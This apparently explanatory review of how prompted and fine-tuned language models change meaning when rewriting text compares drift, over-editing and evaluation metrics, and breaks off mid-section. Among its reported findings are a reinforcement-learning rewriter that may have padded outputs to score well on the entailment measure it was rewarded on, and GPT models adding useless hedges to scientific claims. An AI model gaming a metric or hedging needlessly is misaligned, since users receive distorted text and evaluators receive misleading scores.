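# Fluent rewrites that change the meaning: prompted language models and the limits of reference-based scores

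## What does it mean for a rewrite to change the meaning?

Text rewriting means producing a new version of a text according to an instruction, such as to shorten it, fix its grammar or put it in plain English. Editors and teachers have long done this work, but since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, much of it has gone to large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their rewrites nearly always read well, but they sometimes change the meaning of the original.

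The source is the text that a model has to rewrite. A reference is a human-written rewrite of the same source that researchers use as a standard for scoring. A rewrite is faithful if the source supports every claim in it. Meaning drift is a change in the text's claims that the instruction did not call for. A faithful rewrite can still drift if it leaves out half of the source's claims, because the source may support everything that remains. Whether the omission counts as drift depends on what the instruction allows, which varies widely.

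### What each task permits

| Task | What it asks for | May it add claims? | May it leave claims out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Different words, same content | No | No |
| Simplification | Easier words and sentences | Only to explain what is there | Minor details |
| Style transfer | Another tone, such as formal or friendly | No | No |
| Grammar correction | Errors fixed | No | No |
| Shortening | Fewer words | No | Only what is redundant |
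| Elaboration | More detail | Yes, if true | No |
| Summarisation | The main points | No | Yes, most of them |

Real instructions are messier than the table. Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023) wrote guidelines for the people who produced the test data for *RewriteLM*, a Google paper on training a model to rewrite text. Someone elaborating should add relevant information but not make up facts. Someone paraphrasing should keep the tone, length and format and change as many words as possible. To make a text less formal, the guidelines suggest turning "It is believed that" into "I think that", which replaces a general belief with the author's own. That would be a change of meaning in most rewriting tasks, but here the instruction allows it.

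Grammar correction is the strictest task, at least in its minimal-edit form, which fixes errors and otherwise leaves the phrasing alone. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, distinguish this from fluency correction, which allows new words and restructured sentences as long as the result sounds native. *JFLEG* (2017) introduces a test set of fluency corrections because minimal edits can leave a sentence correct but unnatural.

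Over-editing means changing more wording than the task requires, whether or not the meaning changes. For example, a model over-edits when it restyles a sentence but the task was only to fix a comma. Researchers on grammar correction call this overcorrection. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, study the same behavior in programming, where models rewrite far more code than a bug fix needs. Over-editing and drift often occur together, but neither implies the other. Swapping "big" for "large" in a minimal correction is over-editing, but it preserves the meaning, while deleting "not" changes only one word and can reverse the meaning.

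### Prompting and training

One way to get a rewrite from a language model is to prompt it, which means giving it an instruction and the source without changing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Karpo and Chernodub's simplest prompt asks for a corrected version of a sentence, or a copy if there are no errors. This is zero-shot prompting because the prompt includes no examples. Another of their prompts adds eight pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, which makes it few-shot. Instead of relying on prompting alone, developers can fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task, which changes its weights.

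Instruction tuning trains a model on many kinds of instructions, not just rewriting, so that it learns to do what people ask. Today's chatbots have all had this training, but many earlier models had not, and a model without it tends to continue the user's text instead of following the instructions in it. For that reason, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting*, gave worked examples only to the models without instruction tuning. "Prompted model" can therefore mean a model with or without instruction tuning, and older comparisons of prompted with fine-tuned models depend heavily on which kind the researchers used. Shu and colleagues call RewriteLM instruction-tuned, but they trained it on 24,384 examples of rewriting, so it belongs with the fine-tuned models.

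### Four kinds of drift

*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) sorts the errors in simplified sentences into insertions, deletions and substitutions, and gives a small made-up example of each. Errors that keep the topic and the facts but change how firmly the text asserts them need a fourth category.

- Added claim: "I went on a trip last week" becomes "I went on a trip to Alaska last week".
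- Lost claim or qualifier: "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes "I bought it".
- Altered fact: a shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes one with 200 cats and 200 dogs.
- Shifted stance or certainty: "X may cause Y" becomes "X causes Y".

Recent models produce all four. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), two readers compared 80 rewrites of scientific abstracts, by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, with the originals. One rewrite described a titration procedure that the original never mentioned. Another omitted the name of the method. A finding about Eurasians became one about "Europeans and East Asians", and the word "weakly" was dropped from a reported increase. The readers listed such patterns without counting them, so the paper doesn't show how often they occur. The zero-shot prompt also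 had the models condense the abstract and then expand it again, which probably makes them more likely to lose details and make up new ones.

A rewrite can change the meaning even when the claim it adds is true. One of these rewrites explained that the hippocampus is "a brain region critical for learning and memory", which is textbook knowledge. In a paraphrase, this addition is a mild change in meaning. It would be useful in a simplification for lay readers, and Devaraj and colleagues accept insertions that explain jargon.

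Dropping a short qualifier can change a sentence's meaning substantially. In one sentence pair that Devaraj and colleagues examined, the original let people add passages to the list of cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence dropped those four words, so it also allowed additions to the list in the unmodified version, which the original implicitly forbade.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewrites change the certainty of a claim. Five instruction-tuned models were given short zero-shot instructions to paraphrase or restyle single sentences from science papers and radiology reports. Averaged over the tasks, 30% to 49% of the rewrites expressed a different degree of certainty from the source, depending on the model. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Another language model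 judged the rewrites. Its judgments tracked the average human opinion fairly well, but the human raters agreed with one another only weakly, so the percentages are rough.

A rewrite can also change the meaning by weakening claims. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked models, zero-shot, to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. They then recorded whether each original claim was kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. GPT-6-astra, the newest GPT model in the study, weakened or limited 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%. When the researchers asked only for polishing, no model added more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained. It is unclear whether the changes made for peer review count as drift, because that request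 plausibly permits weakening or retracting some claims. Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's retractions against the full papers and found that most corrected a real overstatement, but most of the added qualifications they checked gave a careful reader nothing useful.

People also disagree about what counts as a changed meaning, so any single figure for how often models change it depends on who judged the rewrites. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-technology researchers judged whether rewrites of scientific claims kept the original meaning. Overall, they found that it was kept in 81.8% of cases, but the strictest researcher saw a changed meaning in 32.7% and the most lenient in 4.7%.

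### Why fluency is no evidence

Faithfulness is a relation between a rewrite and its source. A reader can judge whether the rewrite is fluent without seeing the source, so its fluency is no evidence that it is faithful. "X causes Y" is shorter than "X may cause Y" and just as fluent, but the claim is stronger. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, accordingly score grammaticality, faithfulness and fluency separately when they grade corrections, and warn against treating fluency alone as a sign of a good correction.

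Human ratings support this. Shu and colleagues had five language experts grade rewrites of 80 texts from 0 to 2 on several qualities. All five models, prompted zero-shot, scored at least 1.97 for fluency, about the same as the human rewriters. One of them, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with general instruction tuning, scored a perfect 2 for fluency but 1.72 for preserving content, the lowest of the five models. The human rewriters scored 1.95 for preserving content. These are 2023 models and the gap is modest, but the fluency scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish rewrites that kept the content from those that lost some of it.

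### The five food groups

*RewriteLM* opens with a sample that shows how much a rewrite can change while remaining pleasant to read. The instruction is to rewrite a slightly clumsy text about feeding children "so that it is easy to understand". Shu and colleagues present the result as a target text, the kind of output a model should produce, not as a failure of their model.

Much of the rewriting does what the instruction asked for. "Children" become "kids", a "selection of foods" becomes "different types of food", and an accidental repetition ("develop and develop") disappears. A stricter reader might object to the first sentence, where the way we feed children now "affects" how healthy they are rather than "determines" it. This weakens the claim, and "affects" is no easier for most adults to understand.

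The main problem is in the middle of the rewrite. According to the source, all foods come from one of "the basic food groups", with no number given. It then lists some examples, introduced by "for instance": milk and cheese in dairy, green beans in vegetables, bread in grains, beef in meat, and chocolate in the "fat and sugars group". In the rewrite, there are five groups: dairy, vegetables, grains, meat and beans, and fruits. The rewrite adds the number, the fruits group and the beans in the meat group, and it drops the fats and sugars group. Yet its next sentence still calls chocolate "a fat and sugar food", which leaves chocolate outside the five groups that supposedly contain every food.

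The change also affects the final sentence, where both versions say that children need a certain number of servings from each group every day. Those groups include fats and sugars in the source but fruit in the rewrite, so the dietary advice has changed even though the sentence looks like a harmless paraphrase.

The instruction to make the text easy to understand could justify listing the groups that the source names, but not replacing one of them with another, which explains nothing in the source. The replacement looks more like a correction, perhaps from a familiar food guide. Many parents would prefer the corrected advice, but the task was not to correct the text. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness errors, which contradict the source, from factuality errors, which contradict general knowledge. A rewrite can fix a factuality error by introducing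 a faithfulness error, and a user who wanted an easier version of their own text would have no warning of the change.

The paper has a second target text for the same source, for the instruction "Summarize the text". It also says that there are five food groups, but it lists them as dairy, vegetables, grains, meat, and fats or sweets, which doesn't match the first target's list. It leaves out the chocolate, the green beans and the daily servings, which a summary may do. The number five is still inferred from a list of examples, but this target departs from the source much less than the first one does.

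### Two measurements

Checking every rewrite this closely is slow, so researchers use automatic scores. Many count the words an output shares with a reference. Two others compare the output directly with the source.

The first is the entailment score, also called an NLI score, after natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. A classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is correct given the premise. Zhu, Liu and colleagues run it in both directions. With the source as premise and the output as hypothesis, the score should fall when the output adds a claim. With the two reversed, it should fall when the output has lost one. An ideal classifier would treat the earlier examples like this:

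| Change | Does the output follow from the source? | Does the source follow from the output? |
|---|---|---|
| A trip becomes a trip to Alaska | No | Yes |
| "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes "I bought it" | Yes | No |
| 100 cats become 200 cats | No | No |
| "May cause" becomes "causes" | No | Yes |

The last row is easy to get wrong because dropping "may" removes a word but counts as an addition, since the new sentence makes a stronger claim. The rewritten food-groups paragraph should do badly in both directions, since the source does not support the rewrite's fruits and the rewrite does not support the source's fats and sugars group.

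Which direction of entailment matters depends on the task. A good summary should follow from its source without entailing it, while paraphrases and grammar corrections should score high in both directions. Classifiers fall short of this ideal. The human-written elaborations in the test set of Shu and colleagues were on average twice as long as their sources and still scored 0.92 out of 1 from source to output, which seems high for texts written to add material.

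The second measurement, the edit ratio, concerns wording only. It is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the source into the output, divided by the number of words in the source:

edit ratio = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / words in source

The sentence "The shelter houses 100 cats and 200 dogs" has eight words. Changing 100 to 200 changes the facts with one substitution, for an edit ratio of 1/8, or about 0.13. The rewrite "There are 100 cats and 200 dogs at the shelter" keeps the facts but takes six edits, for a ratio of 0.75. The ratio measures how much a model rewrote, so it alone cannot be used to detect a change in meaning. There is also no single right value. In the same test set, human rewriters averaged 0.37 when shortening, 1.34 when elaborating, and 0.71 overall.

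Published edit ratios should be compared with care. For PaLM 2 without instruction tuning, prompted zero-shot, Shu and colleagues report a ratio of 1.22 and outputs averaging 5.87 times the length of the source. This combination is impossible under the word-level definition, because outputs that long need at least 4.87 insertions for every source word. They presumably computed the ratios for model outputs in some other way. Those ratios may still be useful for ranking the models, but they should not be compared with the human rewriters' 0.71. The same doubt applies to a rule of thumb from Zhu, Liu and colleagues, an overlapping team at Google, that ratios above 0.2 often indicate invented content.

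## Do prompted models drift more than fine-tuned ones?

In 2023, prompted models without instruction tuning drifted far more than models fine-tuned for rewriting. The gap was already small for prompted models with instruction tuning, and later studies disagree about whether prompted or fine-tuned models drift less. In sentence simplification, prompted GPT-4 preserved the meaning better than a fine-tuned model.

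### The RewriteLM results

Shu and colleagues report the widest gap. Their benchmark, OpenRewriteEval, has 1,629 items, each with a source, an instruction and a human rewrite. The sources average 133 words, and the instructions range from "Make the text more formal" to "Rewrite to haiku". The researchers prompted every model zero-shot. Some models had only been pretrained to predict text, while others, including ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 at the time), had also been instruction-tuned. The RewriteLM models had been fine-tuned on rewriting examples, and some were then trained with reinforcement learning to produce outputs that earn a high reward.

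Four of these models are based on the same pretrained model, PaLM 2-S, so comparing their scores shows the effect of each kind of training. The two middle columns give entailment scores. A low score suggests added claims in the first of these columns and lost claims in the second.

| Model | Output follows from source | Source follows from output | Output length / source length |
|---|---|---|---|
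| PaLM 2-S, pretraining only | 0.63 | 0.37 | 5.87 |
| PaLM 2-S, instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2-S, fine-tuned on rewriting | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.61 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.91 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.87 | not reported |

With pretraining alone, PaLM 2-S produced outputs almost six times as long as the sources, and most of these outputs failed to preserve the source's claims. In many cases it was probably continuing the text instead of rewriting it. ChatGPT, also prompted zero-shot, came within 0.01 of the best fine-tuned model on both scores. Citing the 0.63 and 0.37 as evidence against prompting without also citing ChatGPT's scores would omit relevant evidence.

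High entailment scores don't guarantee a usable rewrite. LLaMA-65B, another model that was only pretrained, scored 0.83 in both directions, but its outputs were 4.28 times as long as the source. A model could get such scores by repeating the source several times.

The best fine-tuned model's results are similarly puzzling. When told to elaborate, it wrote outputs 4.22 times as long as the source, yet the entailment classifier scored them 0.99 for following from the source, higher than the much shorter human elaborations. Either the model padded its text with restatements or the classifier missed many of the additions. The model's reward also depended partly on entailment scores, so its training pushed it to score well on this measure.

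The ratings by five language experts, from 0 to 2, are a better check. Fluency could not separate the systems, but content preservation did:

| System | Content preservation | Added nothing unsupported | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.95 | 1.99 | 1.83 |
| Fine-tuned, with reinforcement learning | 1.84 | 1.96 | 1.65 |
| Fine-tuned on rewriting | 1.78 | 1.93 | 1.64 |
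| ChatGPT | 1.78 | 1.96 | 1.48 |
| Alpaca 13B, instruction-tuned | 1.75 | 1.93 | 1.44 |
| PaLM 2-S, instruction-tuned | 1.72 | 1.99 | 1.49 |

The model with reinforcement learning preserved the most content, but it beat ChatGPT by only 0.06 on a two-point scale. The model fine-tuned on examples alone preserved no more than ChatGPT did. The fine-tuned models did better mainly at following the instruction. The scale is also lenient, since a rewrite could lose one or two elements of the meaning and still earn a 2. The experts never rated PaLM 2-S with pretraining only, so the evidence for the large gap comes entirely from automatic scores.

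### A problem with the edit ratios

In the same paper, PaLM 2-S with pretraining only has an edit ratio of 1.22, the best fine-tuned model 0.29 and ChatGPT 0.13, while the human rewrites average 0.71. These figures seem to show that the pretrained model changed the text heavily and ChatGPT changed it very little.

But the model figures are not on the same scale as the human ones. One sign is the 1.22, which is impossible. Another is the 0.29, which is too low because nearly doubling the length of a text takes almost one insertion per source word.

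The reported edit ratios may be word edits divided by the number of characters rather than the number of words. Asked to paraphrase, the small pretrained model PaLM-8B wrote outputs about a third as long as the source and, judging by their entailment scores, mostly unrelated to it. Turning a text into a shorter, unrelated one takes about one edit per source word, so the ratio should be near 1, but the reported ratio is 0.21. Dividing by characters would give roughly that, since English words average about five letters. The other models' figures also fit this explanation.

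If this guess about the calculation is right, ChatGPT's 0.13 corresponds to about 0.65 edits per source word, close to the human average. Either way, the ratios are not evidence that ChatGPT edited less than people do.

### Worked examples instead of training

Li, Nham and colleagues (2025), in *Dr Genré*, tested PaLM 2-S on the same benchmark with few-shot prompts. They call it their base model and describe only the larger model as instruction-tuned. Its outputs averaged 108 words. The outputs scored 0.879 for following from the source and 0.842 for preserving it, almost the same as the instruction-tuned PaLM 2-S in the 2023 results.

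The comparison is loose because the two papers may have used different model versions or classifiers, but the jump from 0.37 to 0.84 is too large to dismiss. Much of the apparent drift in the zero-shot results was probably a failure to identify the task, which a few examples fixed without changing the weights.

Fine-tuning the model on three rewriting tasks raised its scores only slightly, to 0.891 in one direction (up 0.01) and 0.872 in the other (up 0.03). It improved instruction following more. Gemini 1.5 Ultra, acting as an LLM judge (a language model that grades outputs), gave the few-shot model 0.82 out of 1 for following instructions and the fine-tuned model 0.92.

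Li and colleagues blame the few-shot model's lower score on its making too few edits. Their own edit ratios don't support that. The few-shot model edited slightly more than the fine-tuned one on this benchmark, at 0.117 against 0.108. It also edited more on their two other tasks: 0.042 against 0.021 when correcting factual errors, and 0.128 against 0.104 when revising emails. Its problem seems to have been making the wrong edits. (These ratios, too, are probably on a different scale from the 0.729 that the paper gives for its training data, so only comparisons among the models are safe.)

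The longest outputs came from a fine-tuned model, a version of PaLM 2-S that Li and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning with the type of reward Shu and colleagues had used. Its outputs averaged 181 words, and its edit ratio of 0.25 was more than twice that of the few-shot model. It also had the highest entailment scores, 0.926 and 0.883, so a fine-tuned model can over-edit badly while scoring well for keeping the meaning. With separate rewards for following instructions, for coherence and for making few edits, the average length fell to 101 words.

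A sample output that Li and colleagues present as a success shows that fine-tuned models can drift too. In the source, modern combat aircraft have complex systems specific to each aircraft, and this "led to a genre called the 'study sim'", which models those systems as accurately as possible. The model was instructed to move the definition to the start of the paragraph. Its rewrite defines a study sim and then describes the complexity of modern aircraft, but drops the claim that this complexity led to the genre. It also calls the study sim a type of "flight simulator", which is true but not in the source. Li and colleagues say that the rewrite keeps all the relevant information.

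### Fine-tuning small models

Small models that run on a laptop or phone have more to gain from fine-tuning. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Microsoft model with 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to rewrite text boxes from slide presentations. These texts are short and offer little context, so swapping one word can change their meaning. Before fine-tuning, for example, the model narrowed "obligations" to debts.

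The training data consisted of 93,000 text boxes with rewrites by GPT-5-Chat. For the test, GPT-5-Chat graded rewrites of about 1,000 other text boxes on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is better on every row:

| Quality | Phi Silica before | Phi Silica after | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 4.75 | 4.92 | 4.94 |
| Nothing made up | 4.27 | 4.76 | 4.79 |
| Tone | 4.10 | 4.52 | 4.49 |
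| Novelty | 3.59 | 2.92 | 3.13 |
| Fluency | 4.95 | 4.97 | 4.98 |

The fine-tuned model's clearest improvement was that it made up less content. In one text about the service structure of "A.A.", the original model changed the name to "Al-Anon", a separate organisation for the families and friends of alcoholics. The fine-tuned model kept the name. Fluency hardly changed because it was already almost perfect.

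The model also changed less of the text, as the drop in novelty shows. This is expected, because GPT-5-Chat wrote the training rewrites with a setting that favours its most predictable wording. Some of the improvement in preserving meaning may come from changing less.

The main caveat is that GPT-5-Chat wrote the rewrites that Phi Silica learned to imitate, graded the imitations, and then compared them with its own rewrites. In those comparisons, Phi Silica's win rate rose from 22% to 30%, and ties rose from 1% to 6%. GPT-5-Chat still chose its own version 64% of the time, even though it had given the two models nearly identical grades for meaning, so its choices must reflect something else, perhaps style. Tadimeti and colleagues based their grading criteria on an earlier study with human raters, but they report no human ratings of the final outputs.

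It is also unclear how much a better prompt could have helped. Long prompts with many worked examples made the small model worse, so the researchers switched to short ones. They don't specify whether the original model's scores in the final test are zero-shot or few-shot.

Another of the paper's examples suggests that fine-tuning didn't eliminate drift. The fine-tuned model rewrote the list "Interchangeable, Not Interchangeable, New for Old, Old for New" as "Exchangeable, Incompatible, Replacement, Upgrade". Two parts that are not interchangeable need not be incompatible, and "Upgrade" is a poor match for "Old for New" when "New for Old" is only a "Replacement". The paper praises the output's "expressive and context-appropriate vocabulary", but the original model's clumsy "Swappable, Not Swappable" was closer to the source.

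With even smaller models, fine-tuning can make drift worse. In *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification*, Lamelas (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two similar models, all old and tiny by current standards. The fine-tuned models added names, places or other named entities that were missing from the source more often than untuned small models did, and more often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts. In an early check with more random word choice, 57% to 95% of the fine-tuned models' outputs contained at least one such addition.

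This was a student project, and its measure is crude, since correcting the spelling of a name could count as adding an entity. The small models also tended to make texts longer when the task was to simplify them. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that fine-tuning makes every model faithful.

### Style transfer

In style transfer, the best prompted models preserve content about as well as fine-tuned ones, but the choice of model and prompt matters much more. Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, compared zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on only 400 examples. One task was to turn positive sentences into negative ones and the reverse. This changes the opinion on purpose, so preserving content means keeping everything else the same.

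They measured content similarity by converting the source and the output into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculating how closely the vectors point in the same direction. A perfect copy scores 100, so a correct output should score somewhat less. These are some of the results for English:

| Model | Instruction-tuned? | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
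| Llama-2-7B | No | 75.5 | 32.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 80.4 | 43.3 | 81.4 |
| Falcon-7B | No | 75.0 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | No | 24.3 | 63.4 | 80.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | Yes | 78.0 | 74.5 | not tested |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Yes | 65.8 | 77.3 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 81.4 | 81.4 | not tested |

Examples in the prompt helped some models a lot and badly hurt others. Llama-2-7B preserved content fairly well zero-shot but very poorly with examples, the opposite of what the PaLM 2-S results would suggest. Fine-tuning brought all the models of about this size to scores between 79 and 82, including those that had done very badly with prompts. GPT-3.5 reached the same level without fine-tuning.

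A high similarity score can also mean that the model left the text unchanged. With few-shot prompts, BLOOM-7B scored 78.8 for content but changed the sentiment only 32% of the time.

Human raters saw almost no difference in content preservation between prompted and fine-tuned models. On 50 English outputs per system, rated from 1 to 5, few-shot GPT-3.5 scored 4.98 for content, zero-shot GPT-3.5 scored 4.96 and a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B scored 4.90. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models did better overall, but these ratings don't support that conclusion for content.

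More recent comparisons mostly measure style rather than meaning. *RT-SFT* (2026) reports that in three of four subject areas, even a fine-tuned model with 2.7 billion parameters matched the target style more often than a baseline with five examples in the prompt. This result does not show whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen3 model write scientific abstracts in the style of particular authors. The model worked from outlines instead of finished texts, so the task wasn't quite rewriting. Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned versions all stayed on topic about 96% to 97% of the time. Fine-tuning improved the style imitation but lowered the quality of the text. However, the LLM judge that checked the topic only had to decide whether an abstract belonged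 to the same paper as a given introduction, so it would have passed an abstract with a wrong number in it.

A prompted model can preserve the meaning of a long text by leaving most of it unchanged. In *Implementing Long Text Style Transfer with LLMs* (2025), a prompt with the whole text and a sample of the target style preserved the meaning best of the methods tested, but mostly because the model restyled the opening paragraphs and barely changed the rest. Prompting the model one sentence at a time produced more of the target style but lost much more of the meaning. Both methods relied on prompting alone, so whether a prompted model drifts more than a fine-tuned one could depend on which prompt the researchers choose.

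### Sentence simplification

The clearest evidence against the idea that prompted models drift more comes from sentence simplification. *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification* (Wu and Arase, 2024) compared GPT-4, given three examples in its prompt, with Control-T5, one of the best fine-tuned simplification models at the time. Three advanced learners of English marked the errors in 900 outputs from each model and discussed them until they agreed.

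| Error | GPT-4, three-shot | Control-T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with any error | 182 | 329 |
| Meaning changed by word choice | 75 | 176 |
| Meaning changed by sentence structure | 8 | 15 |
| False or unrelated content added | 10 | 43 |
| Important name replaced by something vague | 14 | 104 |
| Harder word than in the source | 100 | 4 |

GPT-4's most common fault was choosing harder words, which makes a simplification worse but does not change the meaning. Control-T5 made more than twice as many word-choice errors that changed the meaning. In one absurd case, it rewrote a sentence in which Orton and his wife "welcomed" Alanna Marie Orton as "Orton gave birth to his wife, Alanna Marie". Both models scored at least 2.98 out of 3 for fluency on every dataset.

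One reason for Control-T5's losses was its training data. On Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors had simplified, raters gave GPT-4 2.66 out of 3 for preserving meaning and Control-T5 only 1.16. The editors' own versions scored 1.67, because they had often cut material to make the articles easier. Control-T5 learned from these versions to delete material, and it deleted more than the editors had. A model fine-tuned on rewrites that leave out much of the source will probably do the same, whether or not its users want that.

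GPT-4 also lost information. One source sentence mentions "mobs with bricks and bottles to ward young black women away from higher education". GPT-4 turned this into "threats stopping them from getting a better education", where "them" refers to children in general. Wu and Arase present this as a case where GPT-4 kept most of the information, and it did keep more than Control-T5, which dropped the main clause. But GPT-4's version no longer mentions race or sex.

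GPT-4 is also a far larger model than Control-T5, so these results don't show whether prompting itself is better than fine-tuning. Cohen, Bul and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Simplify-This* by prompting and fine-tuning the same models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. They tried ten zero-shot and few-shot prompts on each model, as well as the bare instruction "Simplify". They fine-tuned the models on about 124,000 sentence pairs.

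Many of the prompted models copied their input. Given only the instruction, BART-base returned 93% of sentences unchanged on one test set. A copy has no drift, so the prompted models often scored higher for similarity of meaning even though they had simplified nothing.

Cohen and colleagues removed the copies and asked raters to compare the best prompted output with the fine-tuned one. The raters preferred the fine-tuned version in 122 of 260 judgments and the prompted version in 82, with the rest tied. They were choosing the better simplification overall, so their votes don't show which version was more faithful.

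Examples in the prompt seem to help larger models with simplification. *OasisSimp* (2026), which covers English and several Asian languages, found that one to five examples brought the outputs of models such as Gemma and Qwen closer to human references than zero-shot prompts did. The paper interprets this as a better balance between preserving meaning and simplifying, but closeness to a reference is only indirect evidence of that.

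### Instruction tuning, size or task training?

Most of the original gap came from the lack of instruction tuning. General instruction tuning raised PaLM 2-S's entailment scores by 0.27 in one direction and 0.47 in the other. The best rewriting-specific training raised them by 0.33 and 0.50 from the same starting point. General training therefore achieved 82% and 94% of the improvement, although these percentages have all the weaknesses of the scores they are based on.

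The small models in *Simplify-This* support this conclusion. T5-large and Flan-T5-large are nearly the same in size and design, but only Flan-T5 has had instruction tuning. On one test set, T5-large reached only about 45 with the best prompts on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Flan-T5-large reached 87 and copied only 22% of its sources. T5-large also reached 87 after fine-tuning, so it could do the task but needed training to recognise it.

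However, instruction tuning doesn't always work. Flan-PaLM, a 62-billion-parameter model in the RewriteLM comparison, was heavily instruction-tuned but scored only 0.58 and 0.42. It scored 0.98 and 0.74 on paraphrases but did worst on the 606 items based on Wikipedia, with 0.11 and 0.09.

Size alone made little difference within the ranges that Shu and colleagues tested. PaLM without instruction tuning did not improve between 8 and 62 billion parameters, with scores going from 0.30 and 0.12 to 0.25 and 0.11. The instruction-tuned Alpaca had identical scores at 7 and 13 billion. Size seems to matter more among very small models. Mukherjee and colleagues found a marked improvement in overall style-transfer performance between 1 and 3 billion parameters, smaller improvements after that, and none at 30 billion.

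The effect of fine-tuning depends on the task. On OpenRewriteEval, instruction-tuned PaLM 2-S scored 0.98 and 0.93 for paraphrases, and the best fine-tuned version scored 0.98 and 0.94. Both versions scored close to 1 for making a text more formal. Fine-tuning therefore had almost no room to improve these rewrites, at least on this measure. It made a large difference only for elaboration, where the scores rose from 0.60 and 0.49 to 0.99 and 0.77, but these scores seem the least trustworthy because the outputs were so long.

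Phi Silica suggests that small models still benefit from fine-tuning, but Control-T5 shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to drop content. None of these studies compared a fine-tuned version of one of today's strongest models with the same model given only a prompt, so it remains unknown whether fine-tuning would reduce the drift that recent models still show.

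## What does grammar correction show about excess editing?

Grammar correction is the rewriting task where excess edits are easiest to count. Prompted models make many of them by default. A stricter prompt removes a large share, but the models then miss more real errors. The standard score counts every edit that a human corrector did not make as a mistake. Human evaluations suggest, however, that most excess edits don't change the meaning.

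### How to count an excess edit

Minimal-edit correction rules out rephrasing, so researchers can compare a model's edits with a human corrector's and count the extra ones. In fluency correction, an extra edit may be a legitimate improvement.

The strict version suits language learners, who wrote most of the texts in the standard tests. *When Less is More*, from CASS, a language research centre at Lancaster University, argues that a wholesale rewrite hides the mistakes a learner needs to see.

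The usual scoring program, ERRANT, splits the model's output and the reference into individual edits and checks which ones match. Precision is the share of the model's edits that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's edits that the model made. F0.5 combines the two and gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The extra weight reflects the view that a wrong correction is worse than a missed error. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) trace this view to the earlier benchmarks.

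Take the made-up sentence "She buy a big cup of coffees and walk to work". The reference makes three edits: "buys", "coffee" and "walks".

| Output | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes all three errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fixes two and misses one | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Fixes all three, changes "big" to "large" | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Fixes all three, changes "big" to "small" | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

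In the third row, three of four edits are right, so F0.5 is 0.9375 / 1.1875, or 0.79. The harmless synonym lowers the score more than a missed error would, and by exactly as much as "small", which changes what she bought. F0.5 therefore measures over-editing, and it measures changes in meaning only incidentally.

### A plain request

Overcorrection was obvious in the first tests of ChatGPT. *GPT-3.5 for Grammatical Error Correction* (Katinskaia and Yangarber, 2024) cites a 2023 result by Fang and colleagues on the test set of BEA-2019, a collection of mainly learners' essays. ChatGPT, prompted zero-shot, had a recall of 70.5% but a precision of only 32.1%, so about two in three of its edits had no match in the references. Katinskaia and Yangarber measured a precision of 47.4% for a later version of GPT-3.5, also prompted zero-shot.

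Newer models still edit too much when the prompt is plain. Karpo and Chernodub tested six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and one small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on the 4,384 sentences of the BEA-2019 development set. With their plain zero-shot prompt, recall was high, but precision was often below 45%.

They then tried four stricter prompts. The first tells the model to make the smallest possible edits and not to paraphrase or improve the style. The others add eight worked examples, a list of 25 permitted error types, or both. In a further experiment, they put several unrelated sentences into one request, which they call batching. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, in percent:

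| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, zero-shot | 57.6 | 51.1 | 56.2 |
| Minimal edits, zero-shot | 70.2 | 30.7 | 55.8 |
| Minimal edits and error list, zero-shot | 67.9 | 33.9 | 56.6 |
| Minimal edits and eight examples | 66.1 | 40.6 | 58.8 |
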